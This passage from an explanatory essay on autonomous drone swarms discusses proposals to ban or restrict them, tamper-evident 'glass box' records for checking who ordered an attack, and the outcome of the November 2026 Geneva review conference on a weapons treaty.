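- The leading military powers could agree to keep their swarms apart and exclude targets such as nuclear weapons. This would address escalation directly, but they thought states would refuse to give up so much military capability.

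The objection to the third alternative seems to apply at least as strongly to a ban, which would take away more. They answer that a ban might offer enough benefits for governments to make the effort, since it would also settle the legal and ethical objections to letting an algorithm decide whom to kill.

Part of their case is out of date. In 2017 they could argue that it was a good time to act because there was no clear division yet between states that had autonomous weapons and states that did not. Since then, investigators have recovered Russian drones built to pick their final targets without an operator. Treaty negotiators would now have to persuade some states to give up weapons they are already using in a war.

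A ban would also leave several of the strait's dangers in place. If both sides obeyed it, their swarms could no longer exchange attacks every two seconds. But a person could still order 100 drones to strike 10 containers, and B could still mistake a patrol for the start of an invasion.

### The case for keeping the option

States that oppose a ban have military reasons. An autonomous drone resists jamming and avoids the delay between a distant operator's order and the drone's response. A navy may need software to stop a missile that arrives before a sailor can react, and many navies have used such automatic defences for years. These states argue that they need autonomous weapons for their security and that a prohibition could endanger their people, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that opposes their view.

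Supporters also argue that machines could be more restrained than soldiers. A drone feels no fear and has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait to return fire until the situation was clear. Engineers could build such restraint into a swarm. A could program its swarm to accept the loss of 20 drones before replying, an order few commanders would give to pilots. But competition would discourage such restraint. If B's software exploited the delay and destroyed 60 drones before A's swarm replied, A's commanders would probably shorten the wait.

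The strongest objection to a ban is that a state could not tell whether its rival was obeying it. A complying state's swarm might have to wait for an officer's decision while its rival's swarm replied in two seconds. That delay could decide a fight at 500 metres, but at 20 kilometres both sides would have time for human decisions, and the cheating state would gain much less. A and B could therefore reduce the reward for cheating by agreeing to keep their swarms apart.

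### Checking who ordered an attack

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile numbers, because inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a single checkbox on a screen. States would not let a rival read their weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left.

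They propose checking compliance after an attack instead. Every relevant weapon system would contain a "glass box" that securely recorded its sensor data and the commands passed between the weapon and its operators. A state under suspicion would give the encrypted records for the attack to an international monitoring organisation, which would look for evidence that a person had selected the target and ordered the attack.

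The records have to resist tampering because the accused state keeps them. One solution is to use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A would send the code to the monitoring organisation within minutes of an attack and keep the record secret. If B complained a month later, A would hand over the record and the organisation would calculate the code again. A match would show that A had not changed the record since sending the code.

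It would not show that the record was true when A made it. A could feed false data into the box, or assign an operator to click "approve" without looking. The recorded times would help detect the second problem, because an operator who approved 40 attacks in 30 seconds was probably not judging each one. The records could therefore reveal a veto that existed only in name, as well as a missing one.

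Other gaps are harder to close because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records. The evidence has to be stored elsewhere, but a drone with no link can't send it. In the ceasefire example, A could prove that the jammed drones never received its recall order only if it recovered one that had failed to explode.

The monitoring organisation might also need weeks to complete an inquiry, while B's government would have minutes to decide how to respond to its burning ships. Records could still discourage cheating in peacetime and keep a dispute over one attack from worsening the next crisis.

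### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main forum for a treaty is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has discussed autonomous weapons there for years. The group's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Under its terms, nothing in the draft is agreed until everything is.

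Support for turning such drafts into a treaty has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's chairman told delegates that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

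In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol ready by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven other countries had wanted to finish in 2027.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

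The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and raised procedural objections. Either could block the majority under the consensus rule.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft changed on the final night of talks. Løvold supports a treaty and openly criticises the result. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states were to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

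The final mandate is for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

In 2021 the convention's member states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The verb "elaborate" is therefore not new, and it didn't lead to a treaty the first time. But the group now has to draft an instrument, rather than only possible measures or elements.

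Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group has a more definite task and a deadline, but Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could agree on one faster that way, but it would not bind a state that refused to join.

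### How far the talks address escalation

The Geneva talks are mainly about the law of targeting, which governs whom and what armed forces may attack and how much harm to civilians they may cause. In November, delegates argued over whether a new instrument should "clarify" or "codify" existing humanitarian law and when it could add new rules. Løvold's account of the final days mentions no debate about first strikes, hotlines or opposing swarms.

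An attack can be lawful and still start a larger war. Once A and B are fighting, B's warships and radars are ordinary military targets. If A's software correctly identifies a radar and the strike destroys it without harming any civilians, the attack may satisfy the law of targeting. But B may still conclude that A is clearing a path to B's nuclear forces.

Some rules written to protect civilians would also reduce escalation. A requirement for real human control would slow automatic exchanges, and limits on area and duration would make a drone less likely to attack after a ceasefire. Records would help A and B establish what had happened. But participants in a January 2026 consultation complained that the latest draft lacked language agreed earlier on predictability, traceability and reliability (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). All three matter for escalation, because a state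 can't explain an attack to its rival if it can't predict or trace what its own weapons do.

The word "lethal" could leave another gap. Reaching Critical Will warns that an instrument limited to lethal systems would regulate only some autonomous weapons. Depending on how states define the term, the instrument might not cover drones that attack only other drones, although a clash over the strait could begin with such drones. A and B could cover them in their own agreement, which could also set a minimum distance between the swarms and establish a staffed hotline. They would not have to wait until 2028 to sign it.
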